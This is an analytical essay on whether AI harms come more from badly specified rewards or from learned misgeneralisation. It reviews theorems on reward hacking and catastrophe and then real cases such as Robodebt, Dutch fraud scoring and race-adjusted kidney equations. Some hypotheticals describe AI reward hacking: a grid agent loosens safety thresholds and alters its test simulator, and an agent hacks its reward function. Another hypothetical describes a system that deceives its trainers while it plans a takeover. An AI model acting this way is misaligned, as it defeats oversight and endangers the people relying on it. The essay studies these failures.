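Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every slight adjustment to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards scores every policy equally. The result also holds for the set of policies that score close to the best, because that set contains an open set too.

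For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some elaborate policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. No dishwashing robot would ever come across that policy in training, so a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established that slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic.

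### How much designers would have to supply

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address catastrophe directly. In their model, a true reward r* scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. It is too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, r̂. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, which means that they judge outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. (The objective of a system that learns to imitate people is different, because it judges the actions themselves.)

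They define catastrophe using two reference values. Contemporary value, V₀, is the best result a policy can achieve if it reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. Primordial value, V̄, is the best result when a fully capable agent optimises a reward that reflects no such knowledge. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, between the two.

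A capable optimiser with the wrong objective could do more harm than a system that has learned nothing. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network with random settings. It falls over and lies there, useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would do everything in its power to bring about whatever that reward favours, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

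The theorem concerns how much the proxy reveals about the true reward, measured in bits and written I(r*; r̂). If the designer sends the agent k bits of information in any form, the proxy can't contain more than k bits about what the designer wants. I(r*; r̂) is therefore a lower bound on what the designer has to supply. To keep performance at or above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

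Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the average probability, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried; p is the highest such figure. D measures how far the safety threshold is from the result of optimising an arbitrary reward:

- D = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))
- q = V̄ + σ̄/2

σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises that arbitrary reward. D grows roughly in line with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Identifying only one is not enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it. If each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the designer needs a list of about 1,000 safe outcomes, which is why the formula divides by p.

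Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Each outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. A list of alternatives might need millions or billions of these outcomes, which no designer could provide.

These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. For D to reach one terabyte with the same threshold, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Describing one history in full may well take terabytes, but picking out some safe history takes far less if safe ones are reasonably common.

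### The assumptions behind the theorem

The strongest assumption is that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the reward of any other. Real preferences are related, since someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that p now measures whether the agent can reach any outcome in a group.

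Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly lowers the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems plausible for narrow groups. But if the groups are as broad as "the grid stays on", an agent could reach some outcome in most of them, p would be close to 1, and the designer would no longer need a long list of alternatives.

The theorem also assumes that the range of outcomes an agent can reach carries no information about what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same authors, points out that the present state of the world does carry such information, because people have spent a long time improving it and evolved to need the oxygen already in it. An agent that started from this world could learn something about human preferences by observing it.

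The bound also requires the designer to fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then to optimise it extremely well. Nobody has to write the objective by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use, people choose between pairs of answers and a neural network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions supply the reward. The network's information about what people want comes from those choices, so the bound applies to that dataset as it would to a formula.

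If the designer can't supply enough information, the remaining option is to limit the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than contemporary value, however few bits the designer provides, as long as the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or by stopping training early. The farmer would do best to stop the robot when it divides its effort equally. But stopping early gives up some of what a more capable system could have achieved.

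### Harmless examples and quick repairs

OpenAI called the boat's behaviour in CoastRunners "harmless and amusing" and suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it, or that the agent could have learned from watching people race. Marklund and colleagues concede that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically resolve them by changing the objective. These examples suggest that people can find and fix specification errors.

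Marklund and colleagues reply that designers can patch any failure they have identified but cannot list every possible failure in advance. Suppose electricity grid operators reward their agent for reducing outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout, and it alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An operator who thought to protect the thresholds might still have overlooked the simulator.

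Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated correction can work in principle. The designer rewards whichever attributes matter most at the moment and changes the reward as conditions change. For example, the farmer might add a reward for soil once the harvest is large enough. Their guarantee holds only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its objective. If a robot might waste resources without limit, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. They also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

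These conditions are easy to meet in a video game but might be hard to meet with a system much faster than its supervisors. The objection is still good for systems that people can watch and correct. The theorem from Marklund and colleagues doesn't rebut it, because the theorem covers only fixed objectives. They leave updated objectives to future work.

### Whether models pursue reward at all

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will probably not try to maximise their reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no reason to want to.

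Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it just as strongly favours reaching anything that always accompanies the reward, such as the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Turner therefore advises researchers to concentrate on what training builds inside the agent instead of trying to find objectives that are safe to maximise. If Turner is right, the main danger lies in what models learn, which strengthens the opposing case that learned correlations are more dangerous than specification errors.

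Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task, so training should gradually select for the reward-seeking policy. The two would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes replied that reward and task completion may coincide closely enough in an agent's first few examples for it to end up wanting either or both, and that it is difficult to predict which. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a further objection from the writer Gwern, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward.

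The dispute matters less for reward hacking than it may appear, because a mistake in the reward can shape a model's behaviour whatever the model comes to want. In CoastRunners, training reinforced circling in the lagoon because it scored well, and the boat did not need to want points for this to happen. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's claims about agents, but observes that the people who build them are trying to maximise reward.

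Turner's argument is a stronger objection to the theorem about catastrophe, which assumes that an agent is still maximising its proxy when deployed. But developers often finish training a model and then deploy it unchanged. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising anything, and they leave open the question of when it would be safe.

The objection also has limits. Turner later specified that it concerns one family of methods, in which the agent learns which actions to take without building an explicit model of its environment. Turner also wrote in the essay that the analysis did not yet cover language models trained with reinforcement learning after their initial training on text, as today's leading models are.

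### Small errors and missing terms

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but denies that this makes catastrophe likely. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Similarly, more money would serve many of Thorstad's purposes, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter to him as well. To show that catastrophe is likely, one would have to show that AI systems would care far too little about disempowering humanity, or would value something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad does not think the existing examples show this.

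Thorstad also doubts that future systems would receive their goals as crude instructions. When Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours. The model understood the instruction as people would mean it. But a model can understand what people want without acting on it, so the conversation doesn't show what GPT-4o would do after long training on a reward that counted only cures.

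The bound on information also applies to objectives learned from data, so avoiding crude instructions does not fully solve the problem. But Thorstad's example suggests that the missing information might come from the enormous quantities of text that language models learn from, much of which is about what people value. If training can turn what models learn about these values into the objective, designers may already be supplying far more information than they could write down.

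The later paper by Marklund and colleagues helps distinguish a small loss from a catastrophe. It compares an agent's performance with two baselines. The first is the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent, and the second is the value of a world that develops without any relation to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the first baseline. In the building game Minecraft, replacing a city that players had built over many years with randomly chosen blocks would lower performance to the second. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance falls from the first baseline toward the second.

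In the farm example, a specification error could be small in this sense if the robot's reward were 1.1√m + √u, which overvalues the harvest by 10%. The robot would then spend about 5.5 units on the harvest and 4.5 on the soil, and the farmer would lose about 0.1% of the best possible value. If the reward leaves out the soil, the farmer loses 29% of that value, and much more if the robot can also strip the soil. Thorstad is right about the green tea, but a designer who has forgotten the soil, or can't measure it, won't fix the problem by adjusting the weight on the harvest.

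## The case that the two cannot be separated

The arguments for ranking one danger above the other assume that someone who knows how a system failed can tell whether the specification or the learned behaviour was at fault. Rohin Shah thinks this is often impossible. Shah was first author of the 2022 paper that distinguished goal misgeneralisation from flawed specifications, but in an online essay a few months later advised researchers to stop sorting failures into outer misalignment, where the stated objective is wrong, and inner misalignment, where the model's learned aims depart from it. If many failures fit either description, estimates of the harm from each kind depend on who classifies the failures.

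### The pull-request scenario

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers review and, if they approve, merge into the code. Shah imagines developers training an AI system to write pull requests from instructions given in conversation. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the system earns a reward for each merge. They judge every pull request correctly throughout training. Once in use, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless lines of code.

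In a second version of the story, the system noticed that it was being trained. It already intended to take over the world and build the farms, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful. As before, the programmers judged every pull request correctly.

Shah showed both versions to at least ten full-time alignment researchers. Most of them called the version without the hidden plan outer misalignment, and almost all called the version with it inner misalignment. The longer version only adds detail to the shorter one, so both could describe the same events. Anyone who is sure that the longer version is inner misalignment should therefore say the same of the shorter one, or say that it leaves out too much to decide.

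The answers would be consistent if the researchers thought a hidden plan very unlikely and classified the shorter story by its most probable cause, but Shah doubts that many reasoned this way. One of Shah's guesses is that people say "outer" when a story focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the model's thinking, although most serious failures involve both. The poll was informal, and the researchers soon changed their minds when they discussed it. It is evidence that snap judgements are unreliable, but a careful definition might still work, so Shah examines three.

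### What each definition needs

One definition compares objectives, using the same three levels as Rudner and Toner's mug-moving robot: what the designers want, what they build in, and what the system does. A gap between the first two is outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is inner misalignment. But the objective built into the pull-request system could be either "write pull requests that a programmer judges to be useful" or "write pull requests that a programmer will merge". On the farm, people merge useless code, so the system fails at the first objective but achieves the second. The failure is therefore inner misalignment if the first objective was built in, and outer misalignment if the second was.

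Both objectives gave the same rewards throughout training. Choosing between them requires knowing what reward the developers would have given on a human farm, a case that never came up. A reader of Shah's essay objected that developers can often find this out by running the reward program or asking the reviewers. The same reader added that a reward nobody gave cannot have influenced the model, so it is strange to use it to classify the model's behavior. Shah agreed.

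Another definition considers only the feedback that the system received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations. This definition doesn't require anyone to imagine rewards that the system never received, but someone has to define good feedback, and the classification changes with that definition.

| Definition | Story without the hidden plan | Story with the hidden plan |
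|---|---|---|
| Compare objectives | Depends on what the reward would have been on a farm | Depends on what the reward would have been on a farm |
| Check feedback, where good feedback rewards useful work | Inner | Inner |
| Check feedback, where good feedback rewards useful work done for good reasons | Unclear | Outer |

Under the stricter standard, the hidden plan makes this an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that the system did to deceive them. Almost all the researchers had given the opposite answer.

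The remaining definition classifies a failure by its root cause, according to whether it came mainly from incorrect rewards or from the training method's inductive bias. Suppose the reviewers had wrongly approved 20 useless pull requests out of 10,000. Correcting those 20 might have prevented the farms, but so might a training method that was less inclined to generalise from a few odd examples. If either change would have been enough, the failure has no single root cause. Shah thinks such mixed cases are common.

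Shah accepts that some cases are clear. CoastRunners is an example of a badly specified reward, and CoinRun is an example of goal misgeneralisation. In both games the reward is a short piece of code, so anyone can work out what reward it would give in a situation that the agent never met in training. Nobody can be as certain of this when the reward depends on programmers' opinions of pull requests.

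### Moving the boundary

Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, tries to keep the distinction by framing it in three ways. The simplest applies the original reward to the new situation. A competent system's bad behavior is then an outer failure if it still earns a high reward and an inner failure if it earns a low one. Ngo concedes that this becomes blurred when the new situation is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it.

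One refinement is to classify a failure by how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the bad behaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the inductive bias was so strong that almost no correction would have helped. All other failures fall somewhere in between. Researchers could in principle measure this with methods that trace a model's output back to particular training examples.

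Ngo's second framing applies the same question to a model's goals, meaning its internal representations of the features that make it rate an outcome highly. The third, which Ngo calls fairly speculative, covers models that keep learning during use. Under this framing, the feedback was mainly responsible for a failure if better feedback during use would quickly have changed the model's goals. Ngo sets no boundary between a goal that takes 10 updates to change and one that takes 100,000.

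Under these definitions, the classification can also change as technology improves. Developers currently reward models for their behaviour. If researchers learn to reward or penalise what happens inside a network, they could blame more failures on a missing penalty, and those failures would then count as outer. Ngo welcomes this, since a visible mistake in the reward is easier to fix. But anyone comparing the two dangers over time would see failures change category even though the models behaved the same.

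John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* draws the boundary differently, calling a training setup outer-aligned only if every system that does well in training would also do well in use. Under this definition, if a system behaves badly in use, either it was among the best possible systems by the training objective, in which case the objective was at fault, or training failed to find a system that scored better on it. Inner misalignment can therefore occur only when training fails to optimise fully.

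Wentworth's example is evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce our ancestors' reproduction, because they had no contraceptive pills. Evolution "trained" people for reproduction in the ancestral environment, which turned out to be a poor guide to reproduction in the modern one, so Wentworth calls birth control an outer failure. CoinRun would probably be an outer failure too, because moving right was about as good a policy as any while the coin was always at the end of the level. How CoinRun is classified therefore depends on the definition, even though Shah considers it a clear case.

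A critic replied that training conditions never match the real world exactly, so almost every failure would count as outer. Wentworth answered that the training method only has to cope with the changes that matter, but later accepted that the critics were using a different and reasonable definition, under which errors of generalisation count as inner. Wentworth then restated the argument as a claim that a good objective, correct generalisation and full optimisation are together sufficient for alignment. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which label should cover generalisation.

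### Rewards that are themselves learned

The pull-request story is far-fetched, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, creates the same difficulty. The reward itself comes from a trained network, called a reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model can misgeneralise even if every human label is correct.

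Suppose people compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which is usually longer. The reward model may learn to favour length. A chatbot trained on its scores then pads its answers, which looks like reward hacking. But the reward is bad because the reward model learned a correlation, not because people labelled the answers wrongly. The harm comes from the specification if one examines the chatbot, and from learning if one examines the reward model.

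According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), goal misgeneralisation can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking in particular cases. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, consider the two problems distinct but note that a poor proxy can produce similar failures if it works well in training but not in new conditions.

### A defence for rewards based on behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, still finds the distinction useful. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter revised in January 2026, Byrnes considers agents with a reward function, which programmers write, and a separate value function, which the agent learns and uses to judge its plans. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the reward function and what the programmers want, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between the value function and the reward function.

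*Reward Function Design*, another of Byrnes's essays, illustrates inner misalignment with people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but these people have learned to judge taking it as a bad plan. Their refusal is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would have failed to predict it.

Byrnes defends the division for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its effects, which he calls "behaviorist" rewards. He thinks almost every reward in the published research is of this type. With such a reward, one can ask whether training ever rewarded behaviour that the programmers did not want. In the pull-request story it never did, so both versions are inner misalignment. This test gives one answer where Shah's researchers gave two. Oddly, it also classes the padded answers as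 outer misalignment, because the reward model scored them highly, even though a learned correlation caused the high scores.

The division starts to break down if the reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. If a tool could read the agent's plans, the reward could penalise useful work done in order to deceive, and failing to penalise it would be an error in the reward. Byrnes believes that advanced AI will need rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts. An agent that learns only from its outward behaviour can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught, and he expects it to end up avoiding getting caught. His defence of the division therefore works best for training based only on outward behaviour, which he considers dangerous.

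Byrnes also argues that an agent has some inner misalignment, by definition, unless its value function predicts rewards perfectly. But a value function that did so would give a very high value to a plan to hack into the reward function and set the reward to its maximum. In this case, an update that reduced inner misalignment would make the agent more dangerous. Byrnes recommends asking instead whether each update brings the agent's judgements closer to what its designers intended.

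### One hard problem or two

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to using the division as a plan, which would mean writing an objective that captures what people want and training a system to care only about that objective. Turner argues that both halves may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

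Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make diamonds, and trains it to choose plans that an intelligent judge expects to produce many. If the training succeeds completely, the system's goal is a high estimate from the judge. It then has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans would exist. The designer would therefore need a judge that a superintelligent system could never fool. Turner would rather use rewards to build a system whose goal is to make diamonds, because that system would gain nothing by fooling the judge.

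Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves. A model might therefore turn out good even if its objective misdescribes what people want, or bad even if the objective is accurate. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) offers some support from a more ordinary setting. It reports that an objective reflecting how much each type of mistake harms people may not be the best one for training a classifier.

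If Turner is right, identifying a specification error requires knowing what the reward does to the model, not just comparing the reward with what people want. This requirement is also the proposal's weakness, because nobody can yet reliably predict which values a given series of rewards will produce in a large model. Brown and Young have done something similar, but only in toy mazes. Turner points to people as evidence that learning can produce human values without a perfect objective, but their example does not show how to repeat the process in a machine.

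### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics. About 10% of the patients died, according to slides by Caruana (2017), who had worked on the project as a graduate student. The team compared several methods, and neural networks were the most accurate. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives the accuracy of Caruana's network as an AUC of 0.86, which means that the network would rate a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived 86% of the time.

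A less accurate model, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that they often admitted those who had it immediately, sometimes to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The team decided that the neural network was not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that people can inspect.

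Suppose that 15% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but only 6% die with intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients. A model that predicts a 6% risk for patients with asthma is accurate for past patients. If doctors rely on that prediction to send patients with asthma home, the risk rises to 15% or more.

People usually describe the asthma case as a learned correlation, since nobody wrote a rule about asthma. Tal blames the prediction target. The researchers trained the model to predict whether patients died, and the records of deaths were reliable, but the doctors wanted to know who would be likely to die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It would remain even with perfect records, because they would only show what happened under the care patients actually received.

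Both accounts fit the definitions of the two errors. Following the target exactly gave a result that the doctors did not want, and the model also relied on a pattern that nobody had specified. One objection to Tal's account is that critics can describe almost any failure as a badly chosen target once they know the outcome. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people should judge alignment against intentions fixed in advance, not intentions reconstructed from the consequences. Here the doctors already considered asthma a serious risk, so the intention probably existed before the model, even if nobody had stated it.

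### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer and co-authors (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped a large American hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. They compared its risk scores with the health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's future medical cost as a proxy for medical need, and did so about equally well for both groups.

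However, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and co-authors calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

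Using cost in place of illness is much closer to a pure specification error than the asthma case is. Tal treats it as proxy bias, which developers can address by choosing a better label. When Obermeyer and co-authors worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. No such label was available for the pneumonia model, because doctors would have had to withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to record what happens to them under ordinary care. Tal therefore suggests estimating how far the available records depart from the desired target, much as physicists estimate how far a real atomic clock departs from the ideal conditions that define a second.

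Even so, the cost target did harm partly through what the model learned from the data. If cost had reflected illness equally well in both groups, the same target would not have produced this racial gap. The developers chose the wrong target, and it was discriminatory because the data reflected unequal access to care.

### Different repairs

The distinction can still help developers decide what to change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps it for this reason, though it acknowledges that failures of specification and generalisation often interact and amplify each other. For example, the CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, but more varied racecourses would not have fixed the CoastRunners agent, which needed better feedback.

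Shah suggests turning the two categories into steps of a plan. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that provides it. They would then search for new situations in which the system behaves badly, and either add those situations to the training or change the method's inductive bias. Each step depends on the other, because a reviewer who would certainly punish a human farm has no effect on the system if nothing like a farm appears in training, and adding such cases helps little if the reviewer misjudges them.

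Some tools help with both steps. Byrnes's example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could let designers compare the model's goals directly with their intentions. The pneumonia researchers had a simple version of this in their readable models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with a more accurate kind of readable model. People could recognise a pattern like the asthma rule in it and remove that pattern without first settling whether the fault lay in the target or in what the model had learned.

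## Which kind has done more harm so far

Some cases can't be counted under either kind of error. In the hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need, for example, a poor target and a pattern in the data caused the harm together. Welfare, medicine, hiring and generative AI each have clearer cases of both harmful rules or instructions that people wrote and harmful patterns that models learned. In the documented cases, the written rules have harmed far more people, and the largest case involved no machine learning.

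### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Australian benefits for unemployed people and students depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The system took a person's income from tax records, typically for a whole financial year, and averaged it over the fortnights. If the person had reported earning less than this average while receiving benefits, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

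Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, then stops working and claims a student benefit from January to June.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The student truthfully reported no income while on the benefit, but averaging would wrongly assign A$1,000 of income to each of those 13 fortnights. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the false income would reduce it to zero. The government would then demand A$500 for each fortnight, or A$6,500 in total, from someone who owed nothing.

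Deanna Amato had worked and studied in almost exactly this pattern. Her 2019 test case in the Federal Court led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who reported to the later royal commission, a public inquiry. Averaging gives the right figure only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The expert found that, among benefit recipients with any earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. The share was no more than 10% for any of the payments studied.

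If people did not send in further evidence of their income, the discrepancy became a debt. The government collected these debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Justice Beach found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

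People could discover the fault without experimenting with the system. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department warned that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions later rejected averaging in many cases. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government carried on for almost three more years.

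The redress comes to about A$2.4 billion. It consists of the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, A$112 million from a settlement in 2021, A$475 million in compensation that Beach approved in June 2026, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The government had never collected about A$1 billion of the cancelled debts, so the money going back to people, including refunds, is at most about A$1.3 billion.

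About 125,000 people registered for the new robodebt compensation, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most of those eligible can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which could pay more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

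### Fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model for a similar purpose, scoring the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and its training data, and tested what the model had learned.

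The training data described people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", although the fraud label also covered honest mistakes. The training procedure built 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, and each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The city chose the 315 inputs, which included gender, age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. This choice was part of the specification, and arguably a bad part, but nobody wrote a rule for how each input should affect the score.

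Lighthouse Reports isolated the effect of gender by making two copies of the data, setting everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and comparing the scores. It tested other characteristics the same way. Scores were higher for women, parents, young people, people with money problems and people who spoke poor Dutch. Ethnicity was not an input, but other inputs could stand in for it, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

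The model was also poor at finding fraud. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found fraud in 10 of every 100 people, for example, checks based on the model would find it in 15 and not in the other 85.

The scores led to investigations of about 1,000 people a year, or roughly 4,000 in total. In some, investigators checked documents, while in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors. It is not known how many people the model wrongly singled out, because the city did not provide data on its accuracy for different groups. Without the model, the city would presumably have investigated other people, which means much of the harm lay in who came under suspicion. Robodebt, by contrast, created false debts that would not otherwise have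 existed.

Rotterdam's code included a test for whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city suspended the model in 2021. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that external auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results. The city said that similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove.

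Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid these problems. Its model used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly mentioned gender or ethnic background, and the city tested it on past applications before using it on new ones. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results. The first version flagged about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, including 18 wrongly, and about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, including 14 wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore faced a greater risk of a mistaken investigation, although flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong (40% against 33%).

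The city retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. On the earlier applications, this removed most of the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Amsterdam shelved the project that November.

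The Amsterdam pilot did far less damage than Robodebt because it was short, and because the city looked for problems and stopped when it found them. But the city had no equivalent way to correct the pattern its model had learned, whereas Australia could have corrected Robodebt's income averaging by using people's actual fortnightly income.

### A multiplier in a kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The estimate is called eGFR, and a lower figure means worse kidney function. Two common equations in the United States, CKD-EPI and MDRD, multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159 and 1.210 respectively, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). This made their kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same age,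 sex and creatinine level.

Adults on the US transplant list start building up waiting time when their eGFR is 20 or lower or when they start regular dialysis, whichever comes first (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, which gives an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. A white patient could start building up waiting time, but a Black patient could not, because the adjustment would raise the reported eGFR to 20.9 or 21.8, depending on the equation.

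The Black patient would qualify only once their unadjusted figure fell to 17.3 or 16.5. If it fell by two points a year, it would reach those levels about 1.4 or 1.7 years after it reached 20.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), researchers added the race adjustment in 1999 on the basis of studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. The adjustment therefore began as a correlation in data, but it counts here as a coded rule because people wrote it into an equation and laboratories applied it deliberately. Anyone could read the rule, and many laboratory reports printed separate figures for Black patients and everyone else.

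The multiplier nevertheless lasted more than 20 years. Several American medical organisations began to reconsider it in 2019. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how a task force then compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function. National guidelines changed in 2021. The body that runs the US transplant system banned race-based estimates from its rules in July 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to find Black patients already on the waiting list who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to backdate their waiting time.

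Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using national transplant records from January 2022 to June 2025. HCPLive reports that 21,119 patients received credit for lost time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Immediately after the change, Black patients received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), though the rate then declined slowly. The rate for other patients did not change significantly at that point. This makes it more likely that the policy caused the increase, but this comparison cannot rule out other causes.

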